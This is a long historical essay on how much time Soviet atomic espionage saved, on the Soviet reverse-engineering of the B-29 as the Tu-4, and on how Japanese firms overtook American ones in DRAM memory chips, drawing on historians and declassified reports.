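Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb concludes that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies that spying saved two to three years. He reasons that the country already had competent engineers and strong schools of physics and radiochemistry, and that by 1941 its physicists had made much progress in working out the conditions for a nuclear explosion. In his view, they could use the stolen material well because they were already so advanced. His argument explains why the saving was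 limited to a few years, but the exact number does not follow from it, and *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* treats his dates as an expert's guess.

The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists helped found, wrote that the atomic spies together saved the Soviet project about two years, "according to some estimates". It did not name the estimates or explain how they were made.

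Gordin is more doubtful. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, his 2009 history of the end of the atomic monopoly, he grants that the stolen data "surely saved much uncertainty", but he regards it as an open question whether they saved any time, because of the labour that went into checking and adapting them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, and considers a saving of two to three years plausible. The reply is sensible for a design, but the checking still took months of skilled work, which limits the saving.

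Participants had reasons to slant their accounts. From about 1990, Soviet scientists and intelligence veterans quarrelled bitterly over who deserved the credit, and Holloway thought the larger question was whether Russia could create its own technology or had to keep borrowing it from the West. Khariton nevertheless wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. In The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, Mark Kramer, the director of Cold War studies at Harvard, says that espionage helped the scientists much more than they were willing to admit, because it steered them away from false leads. Neither Khariton's tribute nor Kramer's comment includes an estimate of the years saved.

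### Did the design or the plutonium come last?

A project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, so shortening a task outside that chain does not finish the project sooner. The Soviet test could not take place until both a working design and enough plutonium were ready. A stolen design therefore saved time only if, without it, the Soviets would have had a working design later than they had the plutonium.

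The argument can be written as a short formula. Let P be the date when the plutonium was ready, C the date when the copied design was ready, and O the date when the designers would have had a design of their own:

time saved = (the later of O and P) − (the later of C and P)

The plant near Chelyabinsk did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until the summer of 1949. The copy was probably ready by then, since Khariton's bureau had been working on it for three years, so the second term is P. If the designers could have finished their own design by that summer, O is no later than P and the stolen design saved no time. If they could not have finished it before they tested it in September 1951, the stolen design saved two years and four weeks. The 1951 test therefore puts a rough upper limit of two years on the time saved, and the common estimate of one to two years lies in the upper half of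 that range.

The American timeline gives a rough idea of where in the range the answer might lie. Los Alamos reorganised itself around implosion in August 1944 and tested a bomb eleven months later. Without Fuchs, Soviet designers might not have learned that they needed implosion until they had plutonium to examine. If they had learned it from the Chelyabinsk plant's first output in early 1949 and then worked as fast as Los Alamos, they would have tested a bomb in early 1950, about six months later than they did. They had fewer people and less equipment than Los Alamos, so a delay of a year or more seems more likely. But they might have found out sooner, and lost less time, by examining samples from the small Moscow reactor, which had been running since the end of 1946.

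The 1951 test is weak evidence of how long the designers would have needed on their own. Khariton's bureau put the copy first, and after August 1949 nobody urgently needed a second design, so a team that had worked on it from the start might have finished earlier. But the designers might also have taken longer without the experience of studying the American bomb, building a copy and watching it explode. The 1951 date therefore sets an upper limit on the time spying saved only if the delay to their own design was at least as long as the time they gained from that experience.

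The formula also leaves out any help the spies gave to plutonium production. Kurchatov received data on reactors and plutonium, and if the data brought P forward by six months, those six months count in full, whatever happened to the design. But the secrets probably helped plutonium production less than they helped the design, because the project was very short of uranium ore, which drawings could not supply, and had a lot of trouble with the reactor.

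Enriched uranium sets another limit on how much time spying could have saved. Soviet plants began producing it in 1951, so even if the designers had made no progress on implosion, they could probably have built a gun-type uranium bomb that year, or in 1952 if they needed some months to collect enough material. Holloway gives the same dates for a bomb without espionage. But the enrichment plants had also used stolen information, so without any spying this bomb might have come later too.

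A reasonable estimate is therefore that the stolen design saved the Soviet project between six months and two years. Spying may also have saved some time elsewhere in the project. For the total to reach three years, it would have had to speed up the production of bomb material considerably, and there is little evidence that it did.

### Could documents replace skill?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a team without people to pass on the tacit knowledge has to reinvent much of the weapon. On this view, Khariton's group learned what to build from Fuchs's documents but still had to learn how to build it.

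Los Alamos had underestimated the skill involved. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had not foreseen. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the Soviet Union had to recreate the same skills for itself.

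They compare the Soviet Union with Britain, which had documents and also several scientists who had worked on the American bomb. One of them was Fuchs, who worked at Britain's Harwell atomic research centre until his arrest in 1950. Britain too set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, but without American help, because Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, restricting the sharing of nuclear information even with allies. The British ran into many practical problems, changed the design to make it safer to assemble, and tested the bomb in October 1952, more than five years after they had begun.

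MacKenzie and Spinardi take this comparison to mean that even people who had seen the work done could not simply repeat it. But if missing skill had been the main obstacle, Britain should have been faster, not slower, than the Soviet Union, which had the same design only on paper. Plutonium production seems to have held Britain up. Its first large plutonium reactor, at Windscale on the coast of north-west England, started up in October 1950, and the plutonium for the test was ready only in the summer of 1952. The British had worked at Los Alamos but had played almost no part in running the American plutonium reactors, and their government gave the project less priority than Stalin gave his. Most of the five years went on building an industry, so the British case is weak evidence of how long it takes to learn to build the weapon.

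Pakistan's programme is a closer test of how much a design helps by itself. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb in 1982, along with enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up the programme, because Pakistani engineers still had to learn how to build the device. The case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, though the evidence comes from news reports about a secret programme.

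In the Soviet case, documents and skill are less opposed than the argument implies. The spy reports saved the designers from searching for a workable design, but the designers still had to practise. Khariton's group had time to do so during the three years it spent waiting for plutonium.

### Did Fuchs help the Soviet hydrogen bomb?

In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the hydrogen bomb, where Teller presented his early design, the Super. When Fuchs confessed in January 1950, Teller and his allies argued that he might have given the Soviet Union a head start. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war, disagreed. He wrote in a 1952 memorandum that work in 1950 had proved every important point of the 1946 programme wrong, and that Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs must have met "the same failure". *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and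 Mathews, 1990) used the memorandum, by then partly declassified, to argue that Fuchs's information on the hydrogen bomb was worse than worthless.

Teller worried specifically about radiation implosion, the use of radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel. The design that worked, which he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised in 1951, depended on it. Los Alamos had discussed the idea in 1946, and Fuchs knew of it. He told the FBI that he had not passed it on, but he had. According to *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* in Physics Today, Vladimir Barkovsky, a veteran of Soviet intelligence, later described collecting the documents from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948.

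Russian archives support Bethe on the main point. German Goncharov, a physicist at Sarov who worked from the Russian Presidential Archive, concluded that espionage aided early Soviet theory but that Soviet physicists reached many of the important ideas independently. In Holloway's summary of his findings, intelligence reports from the United States first prompted Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb, and Soviet designers worked on a version of Teller's failed design until early 1954. In the late 1940s they did not see how radiation implosion could be used, and neither did Teller or Ulam. The 1953 device was the physicist Andrei Sakharov's own design. He and his colleagues arrived at the two-stage bomb in early 1954 and tested it in November 1955, three years after the American test.

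Hirsch and Mathews suggested another source for the hydrogen bomb's principle, the fallout from the American test of 1952, and Bethe agreed that the three-year interval fitted. Later evidence from Goncharov indicates that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from that test. Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009) reported on a new book that raised the possibility of an unknown spy. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, suspected that there had been several, but historians had documented no major spying on the hydrogen bomb project there. The question may still be open because much of the American record remains classified.

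Fuchs's description of the American atomic bomb saved Soviet designers from having to search for a working design, because Los Alamos had one by 1945. But the hydrogen bomb design that Los Alamos had in 1946 did not work, and his description of it helped to send Soviet designers in the wrong direction, although it also got them started.

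## What did the Soviet Union gain by copying the B-29 bomber?

The Soviet Union needed long-range bombers to use an atomic bomb against a distant enemy. At the end of the war its air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft, but most of them supported the army in the field, and only about 32 were serviceable four-engined bombers, of an outdated and unreliable type. The most advanced bomber of the war was the American B-29 Superfortress, which had a pressurised cabin, remote-controlled guns and radar. Its development cost about 3 billion dollars, more than the Manhattan Project. Soviet engineers copied it part by part in two years and called the copy the Tu-4.

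### Three bombers at Vladivostok

The Soviet government first tried to get heavy bombers through Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying allies. It made three requests, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. Washington refused each time, though it sent medium bombers, fighters and transports.

On 29 July 1944 an American B-29 returning from a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria landed with technical trouble at Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Two more landed there that November, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it could legally keep the planes. It secretly let the crews leave through Iran but kept the planes, and Washington, which wanted good relations with Moscow, did not press hard to get them back.

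Semyon Reidel, a naval test pilot who knew English, went through the first aircraft with a dictionary and the manuals he found on board, relabelled every switch, and flew it in January 1945. The navy reported to Moscow that Soviet industry could not reproduce much of the aircraft's technology.

Andrei Tupolev, a leading Soviet designer of large aircraft, had just begun work on a long-range bomber, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), when Stalin cancelled it and, on 22 June 1945, ordered an exact copy of the B-29. Tupolev thought this foolhardy because he expected his own design to fly farther and carry more bombs. But *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Samolet 64 was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. According to *An American in Moscow*, an article from Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, the Soviet air force did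 not expect a heavy bomber of Soviet design to enter service before the early 1950s.

Tupolev had little power to object. The secret police had arrested him in 1937 on an absurd charge of selling an aircraft design to Germany, and he had worked as a prisoner until 1941. Stalin removed the wartime heads of the air force and the aviation industry for failing to provide a long-range bomber.

Stalin had a practical reason for demanding an exact copy. Changing one part of an aircraft forces changes to the parts that fit with it, so a few small improvements can grow into a new design.

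### Taking one apart

Tupolev's engineers dismantled one B-29 in a Moscow hangar, reversing Boeing's assembly order. They kept a second on the ground for reference and used the third for flight tests and training. They numbered, weighed, measured and photographed the parts of the dismantled aircraft, and specialists worked out what each was made of. Design teams then drew each part, and a factory received the order to make it.

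Smithsonian magazine counts 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings, made by a thousand draughtsmen. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reported the same numbers of parts and drawings when the research came out in 2001. Some accounts give 105,000 as the number of drawings, but the Smithsonian figures are more reliable because Von Hardesty, the museum curator who wrote the article, had interviewed Leonid Kerber, who worked alongside Tupolev on the project, and had help from Russian historians.

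Soviet factories could not always make a part even when they knew what it was made of. Suppliers had to start making alloys that were new to them, as well as plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants that American chemists had only recently developed. Some suppliers asked to use their own products, a few of which were better than the American ones, but Tupolev generally insisted on copying the Boeing sample. A substitute could have unforeseen effects elsewhere in the aircraft, and Beria, who oversaw both the programme and the atomic project, might treat it as treason.

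Copying the B-29 involved 64 design bureaus and some 900 factories and institutes, most of them outside Tupolev's authority, so he persuaded the government to make one senior official in each ministry responsible for that ministry's parts. Anyone who missed a deadline had to explain it to Beria. Tupolev's staff tracked every part on cards and set up a two-floor exhibition showing which components were late and who was responsible. Employees worked 12 to 14 hours a day, and at the busiest times some had one day off a month.

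### A sixteenth of an inch

The B-29's standard aluminium skin was one-sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick. Soviet mills rolled sheet to metric thicknesses and could not supply it, so for each panel the engineers had to choose a sheet that was slightly too thick or slightly too thin.

The choice of sheet thickness affects a panel's resistance to buckling more than its weight. If the alloy and shape stay the same, a panel's weight and the pull it can withstand rise in proportion to its thickness, but the load at which a thin panel buckles rises with roughly the cube of its thickness. The thickest sheet Tupolev used was 1.8 millimetres, 13 per cent thicker than the American standard. A panel made from it weighs 13 per cent more, or about 0.6 kilograms more per square metre, but can take about 46 per cent more load before it buckles. A panel 10 per cent thinner than the original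 is 10 per cent lighter and buckles at a load 27 per cent lower.

Rounding every sheet thickness up would have made the bomber heavier and reduced its range or bomb load, while rounding every thickness down would have made it too weak. The engineers instead worked out how much strength each part needed and chose its sheet accordingly, using thicknesses from 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres. Some areas ended up stronger than on the American aircraft. In others, the engineers accepted smaller safety margins than Soviet rules normally required, to avoid further redesign. The finished Tu-4 was only about 1 per cent, or 340 kilograms, heavier than the B-29.

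Soviet engineers could measure a panel's thickness but not the load that Boeing had designed it to carry. They had to work that out themselves, so even an exact copy required a good deal of original engineering.

### What they did not copy

The engines were the largest exception. Soviet factories had made American Wright engines under licence since the 1930s, and the designer Arkadiy Shvetsov had developed a bigger engine from them. His ASh-73TK produced 2,300 horsepower, compared with 2,200 for the B-29's Wright R-3350. Tupolev also replaced the American machine guns with heavier 23-millimetre cannon, and the radio was based on a later American model that had arrived on Lend-Lease aircraft. Soviet industry could not make tyres large enough for the landing gear, so agents went to the West to buy war-surplus ones.

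The hardest part to copy was the fire-control system, in which gunners inside the pressurised cabin used early computers to aim guns elsewhere on the aircraft. A team under I.I. Toropov copied it successfully, which surprised both Tupolev and Western observers, who had thought Soviet industry incapable of it.

Tupolev's team also reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colours of the interior paint. Stories spread in the West that the engineers had mindlessly copied every blemish, including battle damage. Kerber told Hardesty that the stories were partly true, and that the team copied such details so that Beria's police could not accuse it of ignoring Stalin's order.

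According to CBS News, the copy also inherited some of the B-29's flaws. The best-known flaw, engine fires, cannot have come from copying the engine, because the Tu-4 used a different one. New engines of this size and power tended to overheat in both countries.

### First flight and numbers

The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, almost 23 months after Stalin's order. Three Tu-4s flew over Moscow at an air show on 3 August. A German newspaper had reported the copying the previous November, but most aviation experts had dismissed the story. Western observers at the show took the three bombers for the three missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version that could not have been one of them. Tupolev had built it with the wings and tail of the B-29 he had taken apart.

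Early crews had trouble with propellers, landing gear and overheating engines. During one engine fire, the pilot ordered his crew to jump. Nine of the eleven had done so when the fire went out, and he landed the plane. The Tu-4 entered service in 1948 and became fully operational in mid-1949.

Smithsonian magazine, drawing on Soviet archives, puts the total built at 845, and other counts based on production records differ by only a few aircraft. Ingenium's figure of about 1,000 is probably too high. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US through 1957* (1954) put about 1,000 in operational units at the start of 1954, more than Soviet factories ever built.

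### A copy of an old frontier

The B-29 first flew in September 1942 and went into combat in June 1944. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy, first flew and entered service about five years after the B-29 did. An exact copy can be no newer than its sample, so it enters service behind by at least the time it took to make. Faster work shortens that lag but cannot remove it, and the Soviet engineers had already worked very fast.

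In those five years the frontier had moved to jet aircraft. According to David Winkler's *Searching the Skies* (1997), a history of American air-defence radar, Boeing announced in August 1949 that it would move production of its B-47 jet bomber to Wichita. In the Korean War, which began the next year, Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters shot down American B-29s, showing that improved fighters had made the Soviet copies vulnerable too. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 was also a copy of a four-year-old design, but it remained just as destructive because nobody had found a defence against it.

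Developing the copy further did not solve the problem. Tupolev's Tu-85, a much larger descendant of the Tu-4, flew in January 1951 and had nearly twice the Tu-4's range, but it still had piston engines. The government cancelled it after two prototypes in favour of the turboprop Tu-95, which could fly as far and much faster. The jet-powered Tu-16 began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954.

The Tu-4's other weakness was its short range. A draft estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US through Mid-1955* (1953), called the aircraft "obsolescent" and calculated that it could carry a 10,000-pound bomb load 1,700 nautical miles (about 3,150 kilometres) and return. The table shows what this range meant for an attack from the Chukotski Peninsula in north-east Siberia, the Soviet territory closest to the United States. The CIA had no evidence that the Soviet air force had removed most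 of the guns from any aircraft to extend its range.

| Aircraft and mission | Continental US targets within reach |
|---|---|
| Standard Tu-4, returning | None |
| Standard Tu-4, one way | The north-west, up to a curve from San Diego to Lake Superior |
| Stripped Tu-4, returning | Seattle |
| Stripped Tu-4, one way | Everywhere except Florida |

The CIA knew of no first-class airfields on the peninsula that could support sustained operations, and had little evidence that Soviet crews were practising long flights. It expected 20 to 25 per cent of the aircraft to turn back before reaching their targets, not counting any that American fighters intercepted, and it expected very heavy losses among the rest.

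The Tu-4 could also threaten targets outside the United States. From bases in East Germany, its radius of 1,700 nautical miles covered all of Britain, which had American air bases, and from the Soviet Far East it covered all of Japan. The bomber could attack either country and return.

### Bomber or bomb?

Air & Space Forces Magazine probably overstates the gain when it claims that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons for many years. A Tu-4 first dropped an atomic bomb in a test on 18 October 1951, when the Soviet Union still had only a handful of such weapons. The air force expected a Soviet-designed bomber to enter service in the early 1950s. If that forecast was right, copying the B-29 gave the Soviet Union a usable nuclear force perhaps a year or two sooner, or no sooner if the shortage of bombs was the main constraint. But the forecast may have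 been optimistic, since Soviet factories had often failed to match the quality of a good prototype in mass production. The copy gave the air force a proven design and several years to train crews on it.

### What Soviet industry learned

Hardesty and Walter Boyne, who wrote the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, both think the programme's effect on Soviet industry mattered more than the bomber. During the war, a largely unskilled workforce had built huge numbers of simple aircraft, including 33,000 of one ground-attack type. For the Tu-4, factories had to make tens of thousands of parts to American standards, and thousands of workers learned new skills. Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet space programme, later adopted Tupolev's system of making a named official in each ministry responsible for deliveries.

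Neither author measures this effect or asks what the same factories would have learned from building Samolet 64. Copying arguably taught them more. A designer working on his own aircraft can avoid materials that his suppliers cannot make. Stalin's order left Tupolev few ways to do this, so the suppliers had to improve. But factories also spent effort matching American equipment where they already had something as good.

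### What North America spent

American intelligence knew in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was copying the B-29, but Winkler shows that this did little to increase spending on air defense. Reconnaissance found no bomber bases within striking distance of the United States, which was also the only country with atomic bombs. At the end of 1947, the US Air Defense Command was running two radar stations. The Air Force proposed a network of 411 stations, which the Secretary of Defense considered too expensive. It then proposed 85, which he approved in October 1948, but his successor kept the money for them out of the next budgets.

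The money for radar came after President Truman announced the Soviet atomic test in September 1949. Congress added 40 million dollars a year later, after the Korean War had begun, and the United States and Canada built the Pinetree Line, a chain of radar stations along their border. So the copied bomber alone had not been enough to prompt the spending, but the Soviet bomb would have been a weaker argument for radar if no Soviet aircraft could have carried it to an American city.

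Much larger sums followed. A study that Truman had approved recommended a continental defence system costing 2 billion dollars, according to Noble's *SAGE System*. In October 1953 the government decided to expand air defence, knowing it would cost several billion. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Defense Department, describes a general feeling at the time that money was no object. The results included the DEW Line, a chain of 57 main radar sites across the Arctic, and SAGE, a computer network for directing interceptors.

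Planners designed the most expensive parts of the North American air defense system to stop the Tu-4's successors, although Ingenium's article blames the Tu-4 itself for costing taxpayers "a fantastic sum of money". The existing radar could give some warning of bombers like the B-29, Wainstein and colleagues write, and the DEW Line was meant for the faster jets that intelligence analysts expected later in the 1950s. The analysts expected too many of these jets. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* traces a series of overestimates of Soviet bomber production, the so-called bomber gap, to a Moscow air display in 1955 at which the same ten jet bombers seem to have flown past repeatedly.

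In 1953 the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 180 heavy bombers by mid-1955, while admitting that it had no positive evidence that production had begun. The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, probably made such forecasts easier to believe, since most experts had been wrong to dismiss the first report of the plane.

American spending on air defence was a mixed gain for the Soviet Union. It used up money that might have gone into bombers and missiles aimed at Soviet cities, but it also paid for interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles that made a Tu-4 even less likely to reach its target. The air defence network soon became outdated. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, judged large parts of it obsolete or of marginal value because a Soviet attack would begin with missiles, followed by bombers.

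## How did Japan overtake the United States in memory chips?

A new generation of memory chips arrived every few years, so a copy five years behind its original, like the Tu-4, would have been worth little. Japanese firms had to bring out each generation as early as the Americans did and then make the chips more cheaply. They began developing DRAM in 1972, and by 1981 they held about 70 per cent of the world market for the newest generation.

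### How a memory chip makes money

A DRAM chip stores each bit in a cell made of a transistor and a capacitor. The capacitor either holds a small electric charge or does not, and the transistor is the switch for reading or changing it. Robert Dennard invented this kind of memory at IBM in 1966, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Architecture innovation in the DRAM industry*, and Intel put a 1-kilobit chip into production in 1971.

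The cells form a grid, and the chip finds each one by its row and column. Doubling both the rows and the columns gives four times as many cells. A 16K chip, for example, might have 128 rows and 128 columns, and a 64K chip 256 of each. This takes only one more connecting pin, because the chip receives the row number and then the column number through the same pins. That made quadrupling the capacity a convenient step from one generation to the next. Engineers found room for the extra cells mainly by making them smaller.

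Chips of the same generation are close to interchangeable, so buyers choose by price and reliability. A producer earns money only if its cost per working chip is below the market price. Factories make many chips at once on a round silicon wafer, and a speck of dust or a badly aligned pattern can ruin any of them. The yield is the share of chips that work:

cost per working chip = cost of processing a wafer ÷ (chips on the wafer × yield)

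*The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) cites a study that put the average yield in 1986 at 75 per cent for Japanese firms and 60 per cent for American ones. If their wafers cost the same and held the same number of chips, a working American chip cost 25 per cent more than a Japanese one. Yield improves with practice, so a firm that produces in quantity early lowers its costs and can cut its price to sell more.

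Larger wafers lower the cost too. According to Shin, the industry began moving in the late 1970s from 3-inch wafers to 5-inch ones, which have 2.8 times the area. Keeping quality consistent was harder on the larger wafers, and Japanese firms were more willing than American ones to take that risk.

This makes the timing of investment important. A firm must pay for new equipment with each generation of chips, while prices rise in shortages and fall in gluts, a pattern the industry calls the silicon cycle. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee 2015) describes this cycle in a later period. A firm that stops building during a glut has too little capacity in the next shortage, when profits are highest.

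### Licences and a protected market

Japanese electronics firms had licensed American semiconductor technology since the 1950s, and its owners were often willing to grant licences. AT&T, whose laboratory had invented the transistor, licensed its patents widely because it expected to gain from other firms' improvements.

From 1965 to 1972 the Japanese government helped firms to license foreign technology and largely prevented American chipmakers from building factories in Japan, as they were doing in Europe. NTT, the state telephone company, bought its chips from Japanese suppliers. The government cut its long-standing 15 per cent tariff on integrated circuits to 12 per cent in 1972 and to the American level of 10.1 per cent by 1980. Under American pressure it fully opened the country to imported chips in 1974, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. It lifted the limits on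 foreign investment in the mid-1970s, but by then Japanese firms were almost ready to compete abroad.

Even with protection, Japan produced integrated circuits worth only about $560 million in 1974, against American shipments of about $2.1 billion. But the home market gave Japanese firms a product to practise on. Desktop calculators used nearly half the integrated circuits sold in Japan in the early 1970s, and the firms developed a low-power type of circuit called CMOS for them. American firms preferred a rival type, NMOS, for memory because it was cheaper at first. By 1983 or 1984 CMOS had become cheaper, and much of the Americans' experience was obsolete. Langlois and Steinmueller treat this as a benefit of the kind of customers Japanese firms had, since nobody had chosen calculators as a route to better memory chips.

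Okuyama's *半導体の歴史* ("History of Semiconductors", 2012) dates the start of Japanese DRAM development to 1972, when NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba had seen Intel's 1K chip. The companies had developed a 4K chip by 1974 and a 16K chip by 1976. During the slump after the 1973 oil crisis, they also began shifting from consumer goods towards large computers, which needed a lot of memory.

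### The VLSI project

In 1974 Japanese officials and computer makers heard that IBM was planning a new computer series, Future System, with memory chips of about a million bits (1M) by around 1980. Japanese firms had only just finished the 4K chip. Okuyama calculates that at three years per generation they would have reached 1M in 1988. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) responded with a four-year research project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting very large numbers of transistors on one chip.

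The project ran from 1976 to 1980 and officially cost 73.7 billion yen (about 330 million dollars), of which the government paid 29.1 billion, or about 40 per cent. The museum puts the cost at 110 billion yen, which may include the 40 billion or so that NTT spent on its own chip programme from 1975 to 1981. American officials knew roughly what the project was costing while it was still under way, because the National Bureau of Standards (1978) reported its budget and the government's share.

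The five firms that had begun DRAM development in 1972 took part. METI, the ministry that replaced MITI, counts seven members because it includes two companies the firms had set up together. The research was divided among three organisations.

| Organisation | Who staffed or owned it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Researchers from all five firms and a government laboratory | Basic technology for the 1M chip |
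| Computer Development Laboratories (CDL) | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric | Practical methods for packing more onto a chip |
| NEC-Toshiba Information Systems (NTIS) | NEC, Toshiba | Practical methods for high-performance chips |

CDL and NTIS worked on the 64K and 256K chips, the next two the firms would have to sell. CDL's three owners each did their share of its work on their own premises. Hitachi used a development centre it had opened at one of its factories in December 1975.

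MITI wanted a joint laboratory for political reasons. The firms strongly opposed it but accepted it to get subsidies for their own research. Only 15 to 20 per cent of the budget, or about 11 to 15 billion yen, went to joint laboratories, and company laboratories spent the rest. Much of the joint effort went into drawing circuits with electron beams or X-rays instead of light, but chipmakers were still using light when Langlois and Steinmueller wrote two decades later. Shin counts more than 1,000 patents from the project, most of them for small improvements to manufacturing.

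He thinks the project mattered more because it got the firms to develop the 16K and 64K chips at the same time, instead of trying to match the current American chip.

### Market share by generation

The table takes market shares from Langlois and Steinmueller and dates of first commercial production from *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization* (Chuma and Hashimoto, 2008). Each share is the highest that a country's firms reached in that generation.

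| Chip | First producer | Year | American share (%) | Japanese share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | Intel | 1971 | 95 | 5 |
| 4K | Texas Instruments | 1975 | 83 | 17 |
| 16K | Mostek | 1977 | 59 | 41 |
| 64K | Hitachi | 1980 | 29 | 71 |
| 256K | Fujitsu | 1983 | 8 | 92 |
| 1M | Toshiba | 1986 | 4 | 96 |
| 4M | Hitachi | 1989 | 2 | 98 |

Nine years after Intel's first chip, a Japanese firm was the first to sell a new generation of memory chip. In 1981 Hitachi had 40 per cent of the world market for the 64K chip, Fujitsu 20 per cent and NEC 9 per cent.

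These shares leave out the many chips that IBM and AT&T made for their own use, so American manufacturing did not disappear as completely as they suggest. With those firms and all types of integrated circuit included, the American share of the world total fell from 74 per cent in 1978 to 45 per cent in 1989, while Japan's rose from 20 to 47 per cent.

### The Hewlett-Packard figures

Hewlett-Packard, an American computer and instrument maker, bought 16K chips from Japan and the United States. On 25 March 1980 one of its executives, Richard Anderson, compared three Japanese and three American suppliers at a seminar in Washington. His figures appear in *Manufacturing* (1983), a chapter of an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress.

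| Supplier | Chips rejected on arrival (%) | Failures in use (% per thousand hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese 1 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Japanese 2 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Japanese 3 | 0 | 0.012 |
| American 1 | 0.19 | 0.090 |
| American 2 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| American 3 | 0.19 | 0.267 |

On average, the American chips failed in use ten times as often as the Japanese ones. By these figures, even the best American supplier had about three times as many errors as the worst Japanese supplier and six times as many as the best. Shin repeats a claim that the ratio to the worst Japanese supplier was six.

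The gap then narrowed quickly. Hewlett-Packard also ran new chips for a time before using them, to expose early failures. In the first half of 1980, an average of 0.97 per cent of American chips failed this test, compared with 0.25 per cent of Japanese chips. In the second half, the American rate fell to 0.35 per cent, while the Japanese rate hardly changed. By then, one American supplier was doing better than two of the Japanese suppliers.

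The Office of Technology Assessment also collected figures from other buyers. Japanese 16K chips were again better, with 0.87 per cent rejected on arrival against 1.7 per cent of American ones. American 4K chips did better than Japanese ones, though the comparison included only one Japanese supplier. The Japanese advantage was therefore real but recent, and it applied to the product on which Japanese firms had concentrated.

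### Why Japan pulled ahead

The Computer History Museum's *Consortia pursue storage R&D projects* gives the conventional account that the VLSI project and its commercial follow-up put Japan in the lead in the 64K generation of memory chips. Okuyama partly agrees, but thinks the company laboratories contributed more than the joint one. In his view, the subsidies and the exchange of technology explain why all five firms became competitive at once instead of only one or two.

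The dates suggest that the project played a smaller role. The firms finished developing the 16K chip in 1976, the year the project began, and by mid-1979 they had 42 per cent of the market with it. Hitachi's central laboratory was already working on the 64K chip in 1976. Matsushita, which had no part in the project, announced a chip that met the project's original target of 256K, and the organisers hastily raised the target to 1M. The subsidy was also modest, at about 1.5 billion yen per firm per year if divided equally. The project probably sped up the 64K and 256K chips and helped the weaker firms most, but the catch-up had started without it.

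Patient capital is a stronger explanation. Between 1973 and 1978 Japanese producers spent 17.8 per cent of their semiconductor sales on plant and equipment, compared with 12 per cent for American producers. The Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electrical companies, which could pay for new factories with profits from other products and had access to cheap bank credit under government policy. Most American firms sold only chips, earned less than the average American manufacturer, and cut investment whenever sales fell. IBM and AT&T had more money, but antitrust rules kept them from selling chips on the open market. A recession made American firms slow to expand production of the 16K chip, which gave Japanese firms their opening. Money alone was not enough, though, since Europe's chipmakers also belonged to large electrical companies and stayed behind.

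Good manufacturing practice lowered costs as well as failure rates. Many of the methods were American. The quality-control experts W. E. Deming and J. M. Juran lectured in Japan in the 1950s, and Japanese companies taught the methods to ordinary workers as well as specialists. Matsushita gave new assembly workers a month of training, including a week on quality control, while a new American worker typically got a few minutes of instruction from a foreman. By the end of 1980, Hewlett-Packard's customers would have noticed little difference between the two countries' chips, but Japanese yields were still 15 percentage points higher in 1986. Manufacturing quality therefore helps to explain how Japanese firms could keep selling at low prices after American firms had fixed most of the faults that buyers saw.

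American mistakes best explain the jump in Japan's share from 41 to 71 per cent between the 16K and 64K generations. Japanese firms chose a conservative design for the 64K chip and built on a process they already knew. American firms chose to introduce new designs and new processes at the same time, and Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor all ran into production trouble. By the time they had solved these problems, Japanese firms had more practice and lower costs.

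Part of the American loss came from broader economic conditions. Irwin (2017), in *Trade Shocks and Response, 1979-1992*, notes that a severe recession and then a sharp rise in the dollar between 1980 and 1985 hurt American manufacturers in general. The stronger dollar made Japanese chips cheaper for American buyers, regardless of their quality.

### How the United States responded

Output of 64K chips grew so fast that prices fell steeply, and in 1985 the American chip industry was also in recession. Intel and every other American firm that sold DRAM to other companies stopped making it, except Texas Instruments, which made it in Japan, and Micron Technology, which made it in Idaho.

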